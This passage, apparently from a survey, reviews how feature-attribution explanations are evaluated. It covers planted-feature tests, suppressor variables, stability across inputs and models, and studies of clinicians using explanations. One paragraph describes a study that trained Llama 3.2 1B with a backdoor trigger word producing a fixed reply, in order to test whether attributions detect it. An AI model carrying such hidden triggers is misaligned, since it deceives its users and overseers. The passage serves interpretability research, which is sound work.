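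These scores depend on the choice of key, but the tests can still reveal plain errors. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values, so the gap between 0.055 and 0.470 must come from their estimation methods.

The tests also exposed a discrepancy between the original DeepLIFT paper and the version of the method in Captum, a popular software library. DeepLIFT passes differences from the baseline back through the network. In one network, some features raise the scores of all labels equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so DeepLIFT should give them no credit. Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a normalising step at a different point from the one in the paper, and the error fell to zero when they moved the step to match.

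### From planted features to ordinary models

A failure on a planted feature is easier to interpret than a success. If a method misses a timestamp that a model certainly uses, the method does not always find such features. Finding the timestamp shows only that the method can find one feature in one model. Haufe and colleagues similarly describe benchmarks as useful for ruling methods out but as only partial validation of those that pass.

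Planted features are also unusually easy to find. They typically determine the label without error and appear in a known place, whereas an ordinary model may combine hundreds of weak clues, some of which duplicate each other. The results for BERT and the LSTM show that even changing the network can reverse the ranking of two methods.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how large the gap could be. They trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions responded correctly to the trigger every time. One kept its general abilities, but they trained the other so heavily on the trigger that its accuracy on school maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%.

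The score is roughly the trigger word's share of the positive attribution. When words were removed one at a time, the score was 1.000 for the heavily trained version and 0.078 for the more ordinary one. With Shapley sampling, it fell from 0.669 to 0.057. The attributions may have become worse, or the more ordinary model may have depended more on the rest of the prompt. Correct replies to the trigger don't show which explanation is right, because a model can give them without ignoring everything else.

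Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. A developer plants a feature of the kind they are worried about in their own data, trains a network of the same design and checks whether the method finds the feature. This makes the test closer to the intended use, since only the planted feature differs. The developer should make that feature as faint and as complicated as the ones they fear. A person still has to notice the feature in the explanation.

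### What the answer key should contain

Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all of the attribution to fall inside the altered area, but pixels outside it can also be useful to a network. For example, comparing a patch with its surroundings can help a network detect that the patch is unusually bright. The surrounding pixels have no link to the random labels, but an explanation that highlights them may still describe the model correctly.

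The answer key can instead be based on the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target (the real-world outcome the model predicts), no matter how much it influences the model.

Haufe and colleagues call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if

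feature j has a score that indicates importance ⇒ feature j and the target are statistically dependent

The method must not assign importance to a feature that by itself carries no information about the target, but it may give a low score to a feature that is associated with the target.

Suppressor variables make this requirement difficult to meet. A suppressor has no statistical link with the target, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is high for a young patient may be ordinary for an old one. A model that adjusts for age makes better predictions, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

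### The two-feature case

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through the smallest such case. The target y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the two features are

x₁ = y + h₁

x₂ = h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. Only x₁ contains the signal. Let the noise variances be s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, and let the correlation between h₁ and h₂ be c = 0.8.

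Since the two noises are correlated, x₂ helps to estimate the noise in x₁. The best estimate is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, or about 1.01x₂, so the best linear model subtracts this from x₁ and predicts y from the sign of the result. The subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, which raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%. Rescaling the weights so that their squares sum to 1 gives

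f(x) = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

The uninformative feature, x₂, gets a slightly larger weight than x₁. The size of a weight depends partly on the feature's units, and after adjusting for the fact that x₂ varies less, x₁ has the larger effect. But Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem.

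Consider an input with y = −1 and unusually high noise, so that x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 1.2. Judged by x₁ alone, the label is probably 1. The model's output is 0.21 − 0.85 = −0.64, so it correctly predicts −1. The scores are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| SHAP, marginal version | 0.21 | −0.85 |
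| SHAP, conditional version | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so it necessarily assigns importance to x₂. LIME approximates the model with another linear model and gets approximately the same weights, up to a constant. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. (Wilming and colleagues mistakenly include squared terms in their formula here, but their conclusion that x₂ gets credit still holds.) The marginal version of SHAP gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients because both features average zero in the data.

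The conditional version of SHAP uses the relationship between the features, but it still credits x₂. Learning x₂ first leaves the expected output at zero, but learning it after x₁ changes the expected output because x₂ then reveals how much of x₁ is noise. SHAP averages the two orders, so it credits x₂ with half of this change.

Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The covariance between h₁ and h₂ is 0.506, so the score of x₂ is 0.70 × 0.506 − 0.71 × 0.5, which is zero when calculated with unrounded values. The model removes the part of x₁ that varies with x₂, so its output does not vary with x₂ across the data. Unlike the other scores in the table, Pattern's scores describe the whole dataset and are the same for every input.

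#### Why removal tests reward the suppressor

Removal tests can't show that crediting x₂ is an error, because removing x₂ makes the model worse. Setting x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling its values between examples lowers accuracy to 81%, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to x₁. ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, would also count x₂ as important, since the best possible model without x₂ is only 87% accurate.

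An attribution that gave x₂ a score of zero would therefore look unfaithful. Wilming and colleagues conclude that removal tests have the same limitation as the methods they are supposed to check. But for a specification about the model's behaviour, the tests give the right answer. They mislead when someone takes a good result as evidence that the highlighted features are related to the target.

### Is the association property necessary?

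Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for most uses of attributions because suppressors can cause mistakes. A scientist looking for genes linked to a disease could waste years studying a high-scoring gene that is only a suppressor. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may reject a model that works well. Doctors may also make the opposite mistake and come to believe that a suppressor is a sign of the disease because it gets a high score in every case.

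Their strongest argument is that a method that uses only the model cannot distinguish a suppressor from real evidence about the target. The weights 0.70 and −0.71 would also be the best ones for data in which the noises were independent and both features carried a signal. In that data x₂ would be real evidence, but the model and its gradient would be the same.

The reply is that the model does use x₂, which a developer may need to know. Suppose a new machine makes the two noises independent. The model would keep subtracting x₂, and its accuracy would fall to 81%, below the 87% it could get by ignoring x₂. An explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this risk. Haufe and colleagues accept that some developers need to know which features a model uses, so the disagreement is mainly about how many purposes require more than that.

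They also question what it means to "use" a feature. In the blood pressure example, a patient's blood pressure usually rises with age, and the model's output may not change. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the blood pressure stays the same and the output changes. Attributions based on changing one feature at a time describe the effect of the clerk's error. Sarpong and Commey warn that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

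The phrase "informative about the target" is also ambiguous. For the input (0.3, 1.2), x₁ alone gives a 68% probability that y = 1, and adding x₂ lowers this to 0.2%. Sudjianto and Burakov used a measure for credit records that compares predictions with and without a feature, and by that measure x₂ provides a lot of evidence. It provides none only when considered by itself, which is the sense that applies in the association property.

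The property is also a weak test, because a method that gives every feature a score of zero has it, and so does one that ignores the model and reports each feature's correlation with the target. The property also doesn't guarantee that a score has the right sign. If x₂ also contained a tenth of the signal, so that x₂ = 0.1y + h₂, high values would be slightly more common when y = 1, but the best model would still give x₂ a negative weight. The property would allow a method to give x₂ a negative score, from which a reader could easily conclude that high values are a sign of y = −1.

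A benchmark should therefore use the answer key that matches the specification. The key should include x₂ for a claim about the model, in which case a method that omits it has failed, but not for a claim about the data. Someone who needs both kinds of claim can report each feature's association with the target beside its attribution. A high attribution with no association would suggest a suppressor, although the feature may instead matter only in combination with others.

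### Removing the credit given to suppressors

#### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to models that aren't linear. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model like LIME's, with weights w. It applies this model to training examples, gives more weight to those that resemble the input, and scores each feature by how closely it varies with the result:

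aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where ỹ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The constant λ keeps the scores stable when there are few similar examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output ỹ here instead of the true label, because scores based on the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

They illustrate the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor that helps a model remove d from the other two features. The best model is the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The weights of its local linear approximation always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, and the covariance between x₃ and ỹ is the variance of d times this sum. x₃ therefore gets a score of zero, but LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave it substantial credit in a simulation.

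This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any neighbourhood of the input. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the scores become proportional to the original weights again. A developer must therefore choose between an explanation that is specific to the input and one that reliably excludes suppressors.

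The example also shows a gap in the association property. Whether s₁s₂ is positive depends on both signals, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the label. If the property is taken literally, none of the three features should be credited, yet PatternLocal correctly credits x₁ and x₂. The property would have to refer to groups of features to cover such cases.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which a classifier must distinguish shapes made of four blocks. In some versions, the background noise is smoothed, so a model can use the pixels near a shape to help cancel the noise on the shape. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate.

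With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors ignore the model entirely, so their success shows that a method can score well on this benchmark by finding sharp outlines. The edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer edges. In the examples shown, PatternLocal's highlights matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

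The researchers tuned the settings of every method by comparing its explanations with the known correct ones on separate images. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer with a real model has no correct explanations to tune against, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice. It also needs training examples similar to the input, with the same things in roughly the same places. Medical scans often meet this condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't.

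#### Whitening

Another approach is to change the data before training. Suppressors work because features are correlated, and whitening removes those correlations. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five whitening and related techniques with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images.

Three closely related techniques worked best, on average restoring the explanations to nearly the quality achieved with uncorrelated noise. But the improvement varied between attribution methods and networks, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening gives no general protection against crediting suppressors.

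Their analysis of the two-feature case gave almost the opposite ranking. Only partial regression, one of the two least effective techniques on the images, gave x₂ a weight of zero. This technique replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others. Clark and colleagues expect this result not to hold with more features, because what remains of each feature then depends on a mixture of the rest.

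Even in the two-feature case, the zero is misleading about the whole system. Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.01x₂, the same subtraction the original model learned. The new model ignores the transformed x₂ because the preprocessing has already used the original x₂. If the instrument that measures x₂ broke, the predictions would suffer as much as before, but an explanation of the new model would give the developer no reason to check the instrument.

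## Checking stability across inputs and models

An attribution method can find a planted feature and still give very different scores after a tiny change to the input, or after the developer retrains the model. Stability across inputs matters to people who compare similar cases, such as a doctor who expects similar explanations for two almost identical patients. A small measurement error in a blood test shouldn't change how the features rank. Stability across models matters to people who want to learn about something beyond one model. A scientist looking for genes linked to a disease needs a result that another laboratory could reproduce by training its own model. A developer debugging a deployed model doesn't need stability across models, because another model may have different bugs.

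### Small changes to the input

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here a(x) is the whole list of scores for input x, and ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ is the distance between the lists for x and y. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

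Suppose each feature of the model 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ can change by up to 0.1 from the point (1, 1). The gradient moves from (5, 2) to (5.2, 2.2) at most, a distance of 0.28. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros move from (4, 1) to (4.51, 1.21), a distance of 0.55. This larger change isn't a fault, because the Shapley values must add up to the output, which rises from 5 to 5.72.

Nobody can check every input near a photograph, so Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random ones and kept the largest change in the attribution, which can only underestimate the true maximum. They also rescaled every attribution to a length of 1. Otherwise, dividing all of a method's scores by 100 would make it look more stable.

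A method that gives every input the same scores has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible result, even though it explains nothing. If those scores also don't depend on the model, the method is perfectly stable under retraining. A stability score therefore means little without a measure of faithfulness.

Real methods can show a milder version of this problem. Pereira and colleagues made 20 small changes to each input, averaged the change in the explanation, and grouped the results by model accuracy. For inputs that every model classified correctly, LIME's explanations changed less, with group averages between 0.12 and 0.45, compared with about 1.0 to 1.4 for SHAP. But LIME's scores correlated less with the effects of altering features, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for SHAP. The two methods were about equal on the study's other faithfulness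 criterion. Part of SHAP's instability may be estimation error, since the software used only 200 random samples per explanation and the datasets had 93 features on average. A tester can measure this error by explaining the same input several times.

### When an unstable explanation is right

Some models' outputs change sharply with a small change in input. Suppose a lender's model adds a large penalty once an applicant uses more than half of their credit limit. Applicants at 49% and 51% should get different explanations, and a method that gives them similar explanations hides the threshold.

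A better warning sign is an explanation that changes much more than the model's output does. Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation's infidelity must then be high for at least one nearby input. They give the example of a model with two features, a and b, whose output rises in steps. When b increases from 11.9 to 12.1 with a fixed at 20, the output rises only from 16 to 16.1, but the gradient explanation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), moving all the weight from a to b.

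Smoothing reduces such jumps by averaging the attributions of many inputs near x. SmoothGrad does this for the gradient, and over a wide enough region it gives roughly (0.5, 0.5) at both points. Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The smoothed score predicts this rise, but the gradient predicts no change, so Yeh and colleagues call the gradient unfaithful here. The gradient is right for a small enough change, though. Raising b from 11.9 to 11.95 has no effect on the output, while the smoothed score predicts a rise of 0.025. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a tension between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The specification therefore has to state the size of change the user cares about.

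In experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As Yeh and colleagues widened the region they averaged over, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. For the lender's model, averaging across the threshold would give both applicants the same moderate score for credit use.

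Choosing the most stable method can also mean rejecting the most faithful one. On ImageNet photographs, the attribution with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), making it the least stable. Its low infidelity is expected, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise infidelity for the same kind of change that the test used, but it still best predicted how those changes affected the model's output.

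### Equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can rely on different features. For example, if a credit record contains the same late payment in two columns, each model may use a different column. Researchers call a set of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that this can prevent a ranking of features from having three desirable properties. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its SHAP scores across a dataset. The paper defines the properties as follows:

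- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" here means the ranking agrees with the attribution, whether or not the attribution describes the model correctly. "Complete" does not refer to scores adding up to a total.

The proof takes two correlated features, j and k, and two equally good models that rank them in opposite orders:

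φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′)

A complete ranking has to put either feature j or feature k first. If it puts j first, a stable ranking does the same for f′, but a ranking faithful to f′ has to put k first. If it puts k first, it misdescribes f. This theorem limits how well one ranking can describe several models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what scores reveal about one model.

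The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof, so the remaining question is when models actually rank two features in opposite orders. If the two features are interchangeable in the data, some models must do so, because swapping the two inputs of any model that ranks j above k gives an equally accurate model with the two importance scores swapped.

A high correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important as credit history length and their order was stable. In breast cancer data, however, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks 48% of the time across 50 models.

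The paper also surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature.

### What each way out gives up

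A developer can keep the deployed model's own ranking and give up stability. This is the right choice for debugging, and the paper recommends adding a warning about pairs of features whose order could change after retraining. A developer can instead give up faithfulness and use one fixed order for every model. If two features are interchangeable, their fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

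The paper's preferred solution, called DASH, gives up completeness. The developer trains 25 or more models with different random seeds and averages the importance scores. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal averages, and the developer reports them as tied. To decide which pairs to treat as tied, the paper uses

Z = |average difference between the two scores| / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference and M is the number of models. A Z below 1.96 means a tie. For example, with 25 models, an average difference of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Z is 1, so the data do not justify an order.

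On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of order changes within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Another method, which leaves two features unranked if their confidence intervals overlap, had a rate of 0.2–3.1% but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

Averaging can require many more models when two features differ only slightly. In the breast cancer data, the order of the two size measurements still changed 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The paper reports that this fell to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same models. The paper's formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

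Removing one of the correlated features, or using a training method that always produces the same model from the same data, can also avoid the conflict. Repeatable training mostly hides the problem, because a small change in the data can still reverse the order. Switching to the conditional version of SHAP doesn't help if the features have equal effects.

An explanation averaged over several models doesn't describe any one of them, which matters when a decision needs an explanation. In a simulation of lending with 25 models, the main reason given to 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants depended on which model the lender used. Averaging gave each applicant a stable reason, and the paper recommends it for the notices that US lenders must send. That recommendation is doubtful, because the notice must describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and only one model scored the applicant.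 If that model relied on salary, a notice naming salary and bonus as joint reasons could be wrong. Averages are better suited to scientists, and to lenders who want to know how much their stated reasons depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

### Testing explanations across a set of models

Differences between explanations are less worrying if the models behave differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether the results of several runs are related as they should be. It is useful when nobody knows the right answer for any single run.

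They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained 50 test inputs per dataset with SHAP and LIME, and shifted features by a fixed amount to test five relations:

1. A feature with a higher score should move the output more. The yes-or-no version compares only the highest- and lowest-scoring features.
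2. If two models have the same top feature, changing it should move both outputs in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.
4. Changing a feature with a score near zero should have little effect on the output or the explanation.
5. The effects of changing the top two features should have about the same ratio as their scores.

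The table shows how often each relation failed. For the fourth, it gives the average share of low-scoring features that failed.

| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Higher score, larger effect | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features, different responses | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
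| 4. Low score, little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Effects in proportion to scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Spieker and colleagues compared these results with random attributions. Across all features, the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on houses, and about 0.3 for both on wine, compared with about zero for random scores. The scores from both methods therefore contain information about the models, though not much for wine. Random scores failed the fourth relation every time, but that comparison is less informative because the relation also counts changes in the explanation, and freshly drawn random scores always change.

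Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a failure does not prove that an attribution is wrong. For example, the model x₁ + 2x₂ at (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, has Shapley values of (3, 2), which correctly divide the output of 5. But shifting x₂ changes the output twice as much as shifting x₁ by the same amount, so these scores fail the first and fifth relations. Shifting one feature at a time can also create unfamiliar inputs, especially when features are correlated, as they are in the wine data.

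The third relation produced the most worrying result. Close to 75% of pairs failed it, which is the rate expected if each of the two comparisons it requires were a coin toss. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models. The evidence is limited, since SHAP gave two models different top features in only 10% to 12% of cases. The top two features may also have been nearly tied in those cases, so a small estimation error could reverse them.

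LIME gave almost every model the same top feature, including all 27 wine models. One chemical property may dominate the predictions, or LIME may be missing differences between the models, as a constant attribution would. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which is true. A tester could add a model known to rely on a different feature, such as a planted one, and check whether LIME's top feature changes.

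## Testing whether users can do their task

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still not help anyone make better decisions. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and check what they decide. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 34 of which explicitly measured decisions. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. Only the last increase, of 0.8 percentage points, measures the effect of adding the heat map, and it was not statistically significant.

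Ud Din and colleagues still count this study among the 23 with a positive effect on decisions, so some of the benefit they attribute to explanations came from the models' predictions.

### Designing the test

Researchers should first name the user's task and decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision in terms of what the person doesn't know, the actions they can take and a score for each outcome. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.

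Suppose that 30% of the patients are ill. A doctor who knows only this does best by ordering no biopsies and scores 0.5 on average. A doctor who could identify every ill patient would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The gap between these scores, 0.15, is the most that information about individual patients can add. If the gap is close to zero, the task can't show whether an explanation is useful. Using real patient records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a gap of about 0.12.

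A good test randomly assigns participants to at least three groups. Everyone sees the case and the model's prediction. The first group sees nothing else, the second also sees the real explanation, and the third sees a placebo that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the prediction, such as a bar chart of random scores or an explanation of a different case. If people decide as well with the placebo as with the real explanation, any improvement over the first group comes from something other than the explanation's content, such as looking at the case for longer.

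Researchers need fewer participants if each person tries several versions, but people may improve with practice or remember the cases. *CoAX* (2026) describes a partial solution for a study in which people predicted a model's output. Participants first answered each case without an explanation. In sessions that included explanations, they then answered the same case again with one. The researchers never put a session without explanations second, because participants could have applied what they had learned from explanations in the first session.

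The cases should include some that the model gets wrong. Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. If an explanation with no content leads the clinicians to adopt the model's answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it, their overall accuracy rises to 85%, but their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong falls from 80% to 40%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would make this explanation look useful.

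People may defer to AI even more often than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but an explanation that makes bad advice more persuasive could reduce accuracy further.

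#### Why opinions are not enough

Many studies ask people whether an explanation helped. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a question that one study asked clinicians: "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?" Other studies in the review tested this directly by measuring readers' accuracy before and after they received AI support.

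Measuring users' satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports no significant difference in satisfaction between people given placebo explanations and people given explanations they could act on. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 20 of the 22 studies that measured perceived clinical usefulness reported a positive effect. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did. Clinicians can also misjudge their own understanding, as ophthalmologists often did in a study of 27.

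Research on language models has the same weakness. In *CafGa* (2025), people with no experience of attributions created explanations of a language model's outputs. Experts then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods and chose the most helpful. Their choices show only which explanation they preferred. To measure usefulness, the researchers could have asked the experts to identify the model's wrong answers, and compared their accuracy with that of experts who saw only the answers.

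### What clinicians did with explanations

In the most realistic study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 physicians in a hospital emergency department received a model's predictions with GradCAM heat maps while they treated patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because they received the predictions and heat maps together, the study can't show whether better heat maps would have changed their diagnoses.

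Some studies found harm. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, varied what 28 healthcare professionals saw of an AI's reasoning about breast cancer. High confidence scores raised the professionals' trust, but the professionals relied on the AI too much and became less accurate. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods.

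Explanations have also helped. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images twice, first with only an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The explanation named a visual characteristic that dermatologists use and marked where it appeared. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, on average. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20.

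The version with explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. The study also had no placebo. The explanations contained more than an attribution, so the result doesn't show that a plain heat map would help.

Some evidence favors simpler explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with local, feature-based explanations than with global explanations based on typical examples. The local explanations also made them more willing to accept the AI's advice, so their accuracy when the AI is wrong matters here too.

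### What placebos reveal

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). LIME's highlights may have helped more than random ones, but most of the gain didn't depend on which words were highlighted.

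Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a larger placebo experiment with 796 people recruited online. Ten times, each participant saw bar charts of feature importance for two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, and had to pick the more accurate model. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate.

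Some groups saw SHAP scores, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), and the placebo group saw random scores. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The larger dataset added eight features, most of them categorical.

| Dataset | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| 27 features | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
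| Both together | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

SHAP beat the placebo by 9.3 points with 27 features but only 3.1 points with 19. Participants who saw the placebo's random scores still chose correctly 60.2% of the time, which is suspicious because random scores contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the lower error on the screen, despite instructions not to. This strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which fits the results almost exactly.

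Without the placebo, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over chance. But no group saw the models without any scores, so we can't tell whether random scores helped or hurt. The comparison with ridge and lasso is also hard to interpret, because those groups judged different models as well as different explanations.

### Whom to test

#### Simulated users

Researchers can use software in place of people when they need thousands of decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. They gave the judges the prediction, the features and the SHAP scores. In some conditions they added a summary of the SHAP scores written by one of the same two language models.

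The judges correctly estimated the size of the prediction's error 45.0% of the time without a summary, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a summary of a different week. These differences were not statistically significant. Both summaries made the judges slightly more confident, though the effect of the different week's summary was just short of significance.

Lukassen and colleagues then changed the inputs so that cold weeks had unusually low past consumption and warm weeks unusually high, and asked the judges whether each prediction was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable predictions without summaries but only 15% with them. They recognised slightly more of the reliable predictions with summaries (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the summaries made them more willing to call any prediction reliable. The summaries correctly described the SHAP scores, and the SHAP scores described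 the model's response to the altered inputs, so even a faithful explanation can make an unreliable prediction seem sensible.

The judges are older language models, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently. A simulated user is most useful for checking whether an explanation contains enough information for a task, or for finding problems before an expensive study. It can't show that people will notice the information.

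#### Lay participants

Researchers can use online participants to study how people respond to a display or a placebo when the task needs no special knowledge. Online participants are much easier to recruit than doctors, so researchers can run larger studies and detect smaller effects. But the results are weak evidence of how doctors would respond, since doctors may notice a medically absurd highlight that a lay person would accept.

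#### Domain experts

Testing whether an explanation helps doctors requires a study with doctors, preferably on cases like those they see at work. Such studies are usually small. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found a median of 10 clinicians per study and rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Even the results of a good laboratory study may not hold in a clinic, where doctors have less time and more information about the patient.

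### Which faults explanations reveal

A developer's task is often to decide whether a model is fit for use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues introduced several kinds of fault into image classifiers and checked whether attributions revealed them.

| Fault | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|
| The background predicts the label | Heat maps highlighted the background |
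| 10% of the training labels are wrong | Maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Some weights have become random again | Gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and some versions of LRP barely did |
| The input is unlike the training data | Maps could look normal, though the ranking of pixels usually changed completely |

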